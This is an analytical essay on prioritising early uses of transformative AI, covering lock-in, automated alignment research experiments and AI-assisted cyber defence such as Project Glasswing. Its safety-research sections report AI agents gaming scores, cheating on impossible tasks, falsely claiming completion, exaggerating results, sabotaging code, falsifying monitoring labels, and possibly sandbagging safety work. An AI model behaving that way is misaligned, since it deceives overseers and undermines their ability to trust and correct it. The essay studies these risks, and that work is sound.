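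The last mechanism is power. A company or government that uses its first months of transformative AI to gain a military or commercial advantage can use that advantage to decide what happens next. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes an extreme case, in which a country or company with a temporary technological lead claims unowned resources in the solar system. It might gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and then outgrow everyone else without fighting them. This would happen long after the first uses of transformative AI, but the lead that makes it possible could begin with them.

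### Does fast progress wash out early leads?

All this may matter less if AI improves very quickly. If the AI labour available to a developer doubles every six months, the first three months supply only about 0.7% of the labour of the first three years. Forethought concedes that later owners might be able to repeat all the early work easily, in which case it hardly matters what that work was.

But growth alone does not erase an early lead. Suppose each draw from an urn doubles the number of balls, and all the new balls match the colour drawn. If the first ball is red, red's expected final share rises from 1/2 to 3/4, a bigger jump than in the ordinary urn. The later additions are enormous, but their colour still depends on the balls already in the urn. An early lead disappears only if people decide how to use new labour without regard to how they used the old.

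Sceptics who doubt that the first uses shape later ones are probably right about AI labour itself, because a general model can switch fields easily, so a developer's allocation in January need not determine its allocation in June. Their argument is weaker for institutions, which do not become 100 times easier to reform when compute becomes 100 times cheaper. It is weaker still for power, because whoever gained power from the early uses may also be allocating the later labour.

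### How long could lock-in last?

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks some effects could last about as long as those of extinction. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The causes he lists in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* include AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space.

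AI enforcement could remove some of the usual sources of change. Human institutions change as officials retire, successors reinterpret the rules and soldiers refuse orders. An AI system that enforced a constitution could run as exact copies for centuries, with no successors to reinterpret the rules, so even bad rules could last that long.

MacAskill is not confident that any of these events will happen. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts his arguments that their effects could be path-dependent and extremely persistent, but objects that he gives no evidence that they would make the future predictably better or worse. This is a serious objection for anyone choosing first uses, because knowing that a decision will last is a reason to make it carefully but not a reason to pick one option over another. The possibility of lock-in therefore supports avoiding a few dangerous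 first uses more than it supports any complete ranking.

### Which choices can people take back?

A reversible mistake does harm only until somebody corrects it. *Which questions can’t we punt?* recommends postponing whatever can wait, because AI should greatly increase the capacity for research on strategy. Its rough guess is that this capacity will reach 100 times today's level in about five years, though it could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. If that is even roughly right, people should be most careful now about choices that their better-informed successors could not undo.

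Most first uses have both a reversible part and a part that is hard to reverse.

| First use | Fairly easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | The share of chips it receives | Publishing a method that also makes models more capable |
| Cyber defence | A faulty repair | Revealing a flaw that other people have not yet fixed |
| Protection against pandemics | Funding for a monitoring system | Releasing information that helps someone make a pathogen |
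| Forecasting and reasoning tools | A trial with a few users | Reliance on the tools after older methods and skills have gone |
| Negotiation and commitment tools | Advice and draft terms | An automatically enforced agreement that nobody can amend |
| Capability research | The developer's own use of the new model | Someone else's possession of a copy, or of the method |

Unlike most uses of AI, commitment tools are often meant to be irreversible. Two governments might let AI systems monitor a treaty and impose penalties automatically, so that neither has to trust the other. The promise is credible because it is hard to break, but this also makes the terms hard to correct if they turn out to be foolish.

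Suppose that waiting would show the parties which terms are best. They should then bind themselves now only if:

*cost of waiting > chance that the terms are wrong × loss from being stuck with them*

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the terms are wrong, and the parties would lose 10 units if they were stuck with wrong terms. The expected loss from signing now is 3, so if they would lose 1 by waiting a year, they should wait. If an expiry date cut the loss from wrong terms to 2, the expected loss would fall to 0.6, and signing now would be better. But a promise that is easy to leave is also less credible, so the parties can't keep adding exits until all the risk is gone.

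A temporary agreement to limit a dangerous race passes this test fairly easily, because the danger is close and the agreement expires on its own. A permanent division of resources in space does not, because nobody needs those resources soon. *Which questions can’t we punt?* lists such deals among the matters to postpone. It also warns that coordination technology can help bad actors collude. In that case, people may be bound too early by deals they never agreed to.

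## Should safety research come first?

Safety research is the possible first use most closely connected to the next models. If a developer uses a new system to build a more capable one, somebody has to make the successor safe, and people may be too slow to do it without AI. Carlsmith makes the fullest case for using AI to do safety research, and several experiments in 2026 tested parts of that case.

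### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes a contest between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help build more capable systems, which then do the same work faster. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can safely control to get better at making new systems safe, at judging how dangerous they are, and at holding back development when necessary. This lets them safely use more capable systems, which are better at the same work.

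If AI does most capability research while alignment research still depends on a few slow human researchers, AI will probably become too capable for anyone to control. Carlsmith sees two ways to prevent this. Safety research can keep up by gaining about as much from AI labour as capability research does, or people can restrain capability research. He wants both, because a hard problem needs as much time as possible, but he doubts that the world would sustain a long pause. Restraint would also eventually slow safety research, because researchers would have to keep working with the same models.

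This picture includes only one developer. A reader of the essay objected that each developer has its own level of capability and its own ability to keep systems safe, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had traded some detail for simplicity. That detail matters when choosing first uses, because a developer that puts safety first makes its own models less dangerous, but not a careless rival's, unless the rival adopts its methods or somebody restrains the rival.

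### The sweet spot

Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the stage of development when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but, given the precautions people have taken, cannot disempower humanity. If developers and governments can delay development only for a limited time, he would have them do so during this stage.

Suppose the total acceptable delay is six months, and AI makes safety researchers five times as productive during the sweet spot, when it is useful but can't yet take control. A six-month pause during that period would yield as much research as 30 months of unaided work, compared with only six months' worth if the pause came before AI was useful. After the sweet spot, researchers would have even better help, but from systems capable of taking control.

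Precautions can let people safely use somewhat more capable AI systems. Better computer security, for example, makes it harder for a system to copy itself onto machines outside the developer's control, and AI can help build that security.

Carlsmith isn't sure that anyone will benefit from a sweet spot, when AI systems are useful enough but not yet dangerous. Systems might become dangerous first, or progress might be so fast that the useful stage ends almost immediately. He also questions his own advice to save restraint for later. Early pauses could make later ones easier by giving companies and governments practice at coordinating. And if a developer races towards dangerous systems while promising to stop at the last moment, people have good reason to doubt the promise.

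Gan's work on pauses fits the advice fairly well. In that scenario, the helpful 12-month pause begins when AI can already automate software engineering, so safety researchers have a lot of help from AI. Anthropic now plans a much shorter pause of this kind, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. The company also wants the world to have the option of a longer slowdown so that alignment research can keep up. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it especially uncertain whether anyone could solve alignment if AI fully took over building its successors.

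### Nine copies of Claude

The safety loop requires AI to be good at safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment that tested this on one problem, weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the researchers want the stronger model to learn the task without learning its teacher's mistakes. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems much smarter than they are.

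The experiment measured success as the share of a performance gap that the student recovers:

*share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)*

The best possible score is what the student gets when it trains on correct answers instead of the teacher's. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the best possible score is 80%, a student that gets 70% has recovered half the gap, or 0.5, and a student that gets 60% has recovered none of it.

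The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result was 0.23. Anthropic then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem, each with its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start, such as reweighting the training data. The copies could try any method, run experiments, share code and findings in a forum, and submit results to a server for scoring. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. With the made-up scores above, a student trained with the researchers' best method would get about 65% of questions right, and one trained with the copies' best method would get about 79%.

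The comparison favours the copies in some ways. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the time the copies had. The copies could also submit unlimited attempts. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in the full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that their test data therefore served to select methods. This means the data was no longer an independent check, and a method could win partly by luck.

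Tests on new kinds of task are more informative. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice what the human-tuned method recovered. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. Only some of what the copies discovered therefore worked beyond the tasks where they found it.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its real training system. The result improved by half a point, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the most effective, but according to Wen and colleagues it was one that had scored 0.78. They suspect that they failed to draw a strong enough signal from the larger model, and a single attempt is weak evidence about the other methods. Still, the experiment produced no evidence that the copies' discoveries help at the scale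 where a developer would need them.

The copies also tried to game the score. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On a coding task, another ran the programs instead of having the strong model judge whether they were correct. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they had predicted none of the tricks, and new ones appeared after they closed off the old ones. If a developer put thousands of copies to work on safety, people would need a lot of time to find out which successes were real.

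Solving this problem might also help capability research, because a way to learn from flawed teaching is useful for training any model. This spillover, which nobody in the experiment measured, would also make it harder for an outsider to classify the work as safety or capability research.

### Ten known failures

A second experiment, in August, was closer to the everyday work of training a model to behave well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten problems that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), invented claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a better way to train a small open model. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one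 chip.

The copies tried to raise a combined score on three to five tests. For each test, the researchers measured what fraction of the way the new method moved the model from its untrained score to a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method couldn't win by doing well on one test alone. For example, a method that went halfway on two tests and made no progress on a third would score zero.

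In all ten cases, the top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a test the copies had never seen. Methods that did well on small models kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost all simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke it. The improvements were partial, however, and in follow-up runs on sycophancy the copies closed only 23 to 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

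For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The copies' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. A copy cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the copies' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AI searches for promising methods and people refine them.

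In an earlier version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the repairs made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The experiment was supposed to reject methods that damaged other abilities, but its tests were too small to detect losses below about 11 to 13 points. If a developer made ten such repairs to the same model, the losses might add up.

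Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, a copy had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by luck. None of the 39 became a reported result. This is reassuring about the reported results but less reassuring about future systems, because the copies were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In the study's most relevant test for first uses, a model had to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one contained about 2,400 examples and raised the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the fully trained Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is a small example of Carlsmith's safety loop. But the score covers only the ten known problems, and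 it comes from the same kind of audit that Sonnet was trying to do well on. The two models were also almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general ability, so the test provides little evidence about how a model would align one far more capable than itself.

### Research without a score to raise

In both experiments, people had already decided what counted as success and how to measure it. Much research has no such measure, and AI's record in 2026 is weakest there.

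The developers' own figures show rapid progress. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. The company also tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

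The work as a whole has sped up less than one might expect from these numbers. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was already writing a large majority of the company's code by then, so coding was evidently not the only thing slowing research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up research at the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of the work of writing the code that runs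 finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development. A developer could therefore hand agents some parts of a safety project long before other parts.

Inventing a method is harder. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which two models tried to match a recent human-invented training method they had never seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups exaggerated their success. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew about the method.

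*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions with no numerical score to improve. These were the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and firmly rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

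The agents began well, with ideas much like the authors' own, but abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Another attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

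Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach. But these problems are unlikely to explain such low scores or the agents' failure to obey length limits.

Studies appear to conflict over whether AI still needs people's ideas. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that people are still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues gave the agents finished tests and asked for better scores, whereas *Aligning Autoresearch* studied the creation of new tests. It also finds that research agents are not yet good enough at locating where an agent has cheated. These findings suggest that people's time is now most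 valuable in designing tests and checking results, and that a developer should prepare for both before it gives safety research a large share of its chips.

### Are safety results harder to judge?

The need for human judgement leads to the most serious objection that does not assume a malicious AI. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) argue that even honest AIs doing safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

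Capability researchers usually get quick feedback because they can train a model, measure its performance, change something and try again. Safety researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they cannot safely give it that chance. They have to judge the real system from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Experts can get such judgements wrong together, as most 19th-century physicists did when they believed that light travels through an invisible "aether". Physicists eventually discovered their mistake through experiments, but people might release a dangerous AI system before they discover that they were wrong about its safety.

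Mistakes are harder to catch in research done by AI. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, and copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. Developers can already see simpler forms of the problem. When Bowkis and colleagues were writing, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time.

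A lot of evidence can still be misleading if it shares a blind spot. Suppose each of ten safety tests has a 10% chance of missing a danger. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if there is also a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and therefore miss the danger, the chance that they all miss it rises to about 5%, and another thousand tests built on that assumption would hardly reduce it. AI labour can easily produce the thousand tests, but somebody still has to notice the false assumption.

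Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, replies that much alignment research is easier to judge than this. He compares it with ordinary science, where people test hypotheses with experiments or verify proofs. That is harder than checking whether a number went up, but people have a good record at it. He worries more about conceptual work, which people can judge mainly by thinking about it, as in philosophy. He plans to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. He also expects some help from industry, because companies need to check AI's work in many other profitable fields, though their solutions could come too late.

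The 2026 evidence supports the first half of this plan better than the second. AI can already find useful ways to reduce failures that people know how to measure, but it has not yet been shown to identify which failures they should measure.

A simple formula shows what this means for dividing up the chips. If AI speeds up one part of the work and people have to do the rest at their usual pace, the overall speed-up is:

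*speed-up = 1 ÷ (people's share + AI's share ÷ AI's speed)*

Suppose AI can do 90% of capability research but only 50% of alignment research, and does its part ten times as fast as people. Capability research then becomes 5.3 times as fast and alignment research only 1.8 times as fast. To keep the original ratio between the two, developers would have to slow capability research to about a third of its new pace. More chips for alignment would not close the gap, because even infinitely fast AI could only double the speed of alignment research.

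These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the formula shows a problem with simply giving safety research most of the AI labour. Once people can't keep up with the results, extra AI copies add little, and the chips might do more good in cyber defence or another protective use. A developer that still wants safety to keep pace with capabilities then has to train more people to check results, find more checking that AI can do reliably, or slow capability research.

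### Could a system do the work badly on purpose?

The mistakes discussed so far are honest ones, but Carlsmith also considers AI systems that want power and therefore don't want people to control them. Such a system might do careless safety research, or hide that it could do better, while working hard on capability research. Putting safety first would then give people false confidence while more powerful models were arriving.

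There is some evidence that models will sabotage work. In July 2026, Anthropic announced four case studies of frontier models from several developers on its *Alignment Science Blog*. The models' behaviour included sabotaging code and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. The case studies show that this behaviour can happen, but they do not measure how often it happens in normal use. An act of sabotage also does not prove that a model has a lasting plan to gain power.

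Carlsmith thinks the systems that developers want to use may not have hostile plans, or that developers may be able to detect and remove such plans. If neither is true, people might still get useful research from a hostile system, but he finds this option scary and thinks it would require very good checks on the research itself.

The danger varies with the task. In the August experiment, a deliberately bad training method would have scored poorly on tests that the copies did not control. But a dishonest essay about why a future system will be safe might persuade its readers for years. A developer that doubts its model should therefore start it on tasks with independent measures of success. The developer should also start early, since Carlsmith expects the risk of scheming to be much higher later in an intelligence explosion.

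### Must people make progress first?

Some researchers think the plan to use AI for alignment research has its steps in the wrong order. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that people must achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively to work on it. Otherwise, they argued, the plan assumes that untrustworthy AIs will somehow solve the problem for their makers. As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further. They thought people should not attempt the technical work at their present level of ability, and should first make human minds more capable. That could take a long time, so it would probably require a long global pause in AI development.

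Carlsmith answers with an idea from the researcher Jan Leike, the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building it should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence. So if people could build a safe superintelligence without AI help, they could also build the AI researcher, which would then help them with the remaining work. They would not have to hand over control to it, because they could keep checking its work and step in when they found a problem.

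The argument is sound given its assumption that unaided people could succeed. If they could build neither, they would have to give up on superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers, as the institute recommends. Carlsmith accepts that this may be necessary, but he thinks it would be foolish to assume so now, before anyone has seriously tried to automate the research.

The experiments of 2026 are evidence against the claim that AI labour is useless until people make radical progress on alignment. But critics mainly doubt that the methods AI finds for small or roughly equal models will work on a system much smarter than its supervisors, and the experiments don't settle that. The disagreement is partly about how much time there is. People could work out the foundations first if governments could enforce a pause of decades, but human researchers working alone will probably not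 finish if the pause lasts only months.

Even someone who expects the critics to be right has a reason to use AI for some safety research early. Carlsmith points out that this research could produce evidence that the problem is too hard for the usual approach, and that evidence might persuade governments to agree to the pause the critics want.

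## Should cyber defence come first?

Cyber defence avoids one of the main difficulties of safety research, because engineers can usually confirm that a software flaw is real by reproducing it. It also has a natural deadline, because defenders lose the chance to act first once attackers have a model that is good at finding flaws.

### The same skill on both sides

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its owner never intended, such as read private files or take control of the machine. To find one, a person or an AI studies the program, guesses where it might fail and tests the guess. Defenders and attackers both do this work, but defenders then write a repair, called a patch, while attackers write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw.

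*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide for AI developers, compares five offensive skills with their defensive counterparts and finds that they overlap considerably. An AI that automatically tests a network's defences shows the owner which weaknesses to repair, but would show an intruder the same weaknesses. A developer therefore can't easily build the defensive skill without also building the offensive one.

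Attackers need one way in, whereas defenders have to close them all. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers have a 5% chance of finding each one within a year. If *n* flaws remain, the chance that attackers find at least one is:

*risk = 1 − 0.95ⁿ*

With all 100 flaws unrepaired, the risk is 99%. Repairing 50 lowers it only to 92%, repairing 90 lowers it to 40%, and repairing 99 lowers it to 5%. Most of the benefit comes from the last repairs, so defenders with limited time may do better to fix nearly all the flaws in a few important programs than to fix some of the flaws in many.

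Defenders have advantages too. They can often see code that outsiders can't, and they can search it for flaws before release. A repair, once installed, closes a flaw to every attacker. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, faster searching will eventually find them all, so better AI could favour defence in the long run. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) makes this prediction but warns of a dangerous period before then, in which people find flaws quickly and repair them slowly.

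If defenders had a capability that attackers lacked, this head start would let them get through much of that period early. It is especially valuable if different models tend to find the same flaws, because defenders can then fix the ones attackers would have found first. That helps more than fixing the same number at random.

### Promote, manage or deny

*Asymmetry by Design* introduced the term "differential access" for controlling who can use a model's cyber skills so that defenders gain an advantage. It criticises developers for restricting a capability because of the harm it could do, without asking whether important defenders could use it safely. Attackers may still steal the model, build their own or use a freely available one slightly behind the frontier, leaving defenders less prepared. The proposal has three levels.

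| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets the capability | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities | As many defenders as possible, often along with everyone else | Attackers can use it too |
| Manage access | Medium-risk capabilities | Vetted defenders, with more freedom for the most trusted | Checks are complicated and slow down legitimate users |
| Deny by default | Capabilities that could give a small gang the power of a state | A select few, under close monitoring | Most defenders go without |

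Defenders have priority under all three, including the last. Even a government that kept the most dangerous model to itself could use it to test other organisations' defences and tell them what to repair.

A developer would choose a level by rating its model in each area of cyber skill, from 0 (no ability) to 6 (the ability of a well-resourced state), and using the highest score. It would then consider how securely each defender could use the model and how many people depend on that defender. The makers of operating systems do well on both. Many hospitals, schools and water utilities are attractive targets but have little money or expertise, so *Asymmetry by Design* recommends starting with the suppliers and security companies that serve them. This works only if the protection reaches those customers.

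### Project Glasswing

The main real-world test of a defence-first release began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous to release to the public, so it gave the model to about 50 organisations it had chosen, through Project Glasswing. The members included Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out that they had suggested much the same approach in the 2025 proposal, with a small coalition repairing the most widely used software before attackers could catch up.

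The first members were mostly large American companies. In June, Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). The company did not name the new members, but Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations*, reports that they included power, water and healthcare organisations. Those sectors had therefore waited about two months for direct access.

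On 22 May, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of these, among 2,000 bugs in its most important systems. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers and knew of 97 patches, according to its public count (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

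The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Between the two dates, Anthropic's total grew by roughly 650 reports a month, while maintainers patched about 100 a month. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

This calculation probably overstates the remaining work. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and maintainers may decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing. They also sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. But the number of patches overstates how much protection people have, because it doesn't measure how many users have installed them.

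People have to do much of the work between finding a flaw and fixing it. Outside security firms reproduce Anthropic's findings and judge how serious they are, and maintainers then design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Claude had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, but the firms had reviewed only 6,376. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. Some maintainers were so overwhelmed that they asked the company to send reports more slowly.

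Companies that repaired their own code moved faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That model was already publicly available and weaker than Mythos Preview. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but the contrast suggests that repair depends more on having staff who can change the code than on having the strongest model.

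In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's records about five months into the programme. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. Among flaws that both Claude and the project's maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Claude's own counts of serious flaws should therefore be revised down considerably. Anthropic also reported 421 patches overall, but its detailed list showed only 202. Even 421 was less than 2% of the 26,153 findings at the time, so repair was far behind on either figure.

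### OpenAI's broader approach

In February 2026, OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gave more people access to cyber capabilities and used automated checks to verify individuals' identities. In April, OpenAI set out to expand it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that protect critical software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Members could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refuses fewer legitimate security requests.

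OpenAI's stated principle is to give defenders broad access that increases with trust and safeguards (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). In May 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme but kept the specialised cyber version in a limited preview (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

A volunteer who maintains important software is more likely to get help from an access programme that admits thousands of people than from one that admits 50 organisations. But each extra account also gives attackers another chance to get in with a false identity or a stolen password. The broader programme therefore suits a model that is only slightly better than the ones attackers already have, but a model whose misuse would be disastrous is better limited to the narrower programme.

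The two companies have since become more alike. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes how Anthropic now offers its restricted model to organisations that pass its verification programmes. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon criticised both companies for having no concrete plan to turn access into protection for the organisations that need it most. For example, a hospital can pass an identity check and still have nobody who can run the model or act on its findings.

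### How long did the head start last?

The length of the head start depends on which ability attackers are waiting for. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Other models could already find many. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Mythos Preview later helped Mozilla find over ten times as many, although Mozilla may also have searched harder. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore mainly denied attackers its unusual ability to exploit flaws.

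Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began. On 22 May, the company had said that no developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted the quick change of position. If defenders needed all the protection secrecy could give, nine weeks was very little time to repair thousands of programs.

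But the public didn't get Mythos Preview's full cyber abilities in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that separate AI systems detect requests about cybersecurity and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Outside testers tried for more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards, although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Vetted defenders received the same model with the cyber safeguards removed. Three days later, Anthropic suspended access to both versions after a US government directive, so defenders also lost the new model.

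Downloadable models are a better measure of when a head start ends, because their developers can't monitor what users do or withdraw the copies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro downloadable on 4 November, almost seven months after Glasswing began. Ee and Kraprayoon had used past trends to estimate a similar gap, eight months, between the best models and the best downloadable ones.

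Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. A single test doesn't show that the model is as capable as Mythos Preview, so attackers may still lack an equivalent. But they may not need another release to get one, because further training and better scaffolding can improve a downloaded model's cyber skills at a fraction of the cost of building a new one.

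Two days before Kimi's release, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws on Anthropic's list. At that rate, many would have remained unpatched whether restricted access lasted ten weeks or ten months.

### The PHP emergency

In October, defenders had to repair a flaw while news of it was spreading. PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs on more than 70% of websites, had two critical vulnerabilities. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that a 2024 security audit had found one of them. The PHP security team made decisions by consensus, and every possible fix risked breaking or slowing websites. Nobody knew how attackers could use the flaw to take control of a server, so work on a fix stopped and restarted for months.

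On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws after AI-assisted reviews of PHP. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them. The new reviews helped with the older flaw by showing how much damage it could do. The PHP Foundation then made the repair its top priority and prepared to release it to everyone at once, ten weeks after the report.

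On Friday 16 October, Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, a company that distributes secure software, learned that a PHP problem was coming. Lorenc says, in an account quoted in *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the company found the flaw itself that night. Knowing that there was something to find may have been enough of a clue for a capable team with AI. Software maintainers usually get 90 days to repair a flaw before its discoverer publishes the details, and that custom is much riskier if others can find the flaw in an evening.

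*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the patches. Rumours reached social media on 19 October. Calif then accidentally published a demonstration video, and other people began trying to build working exploits from it. The PHP Foundation had seen no working exploits by Tuesday evening, but it brought the release forward by a day.

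Chainguard shipped repaired versions to its own customers more than six hours early. This protected them sooner, but the foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while every other user was still waiting for it. A skilled reader can work out the flaw from what a patch changes in the program. Even after an orderly release, attackers may therefore find the flaw before some users have installed the repair.

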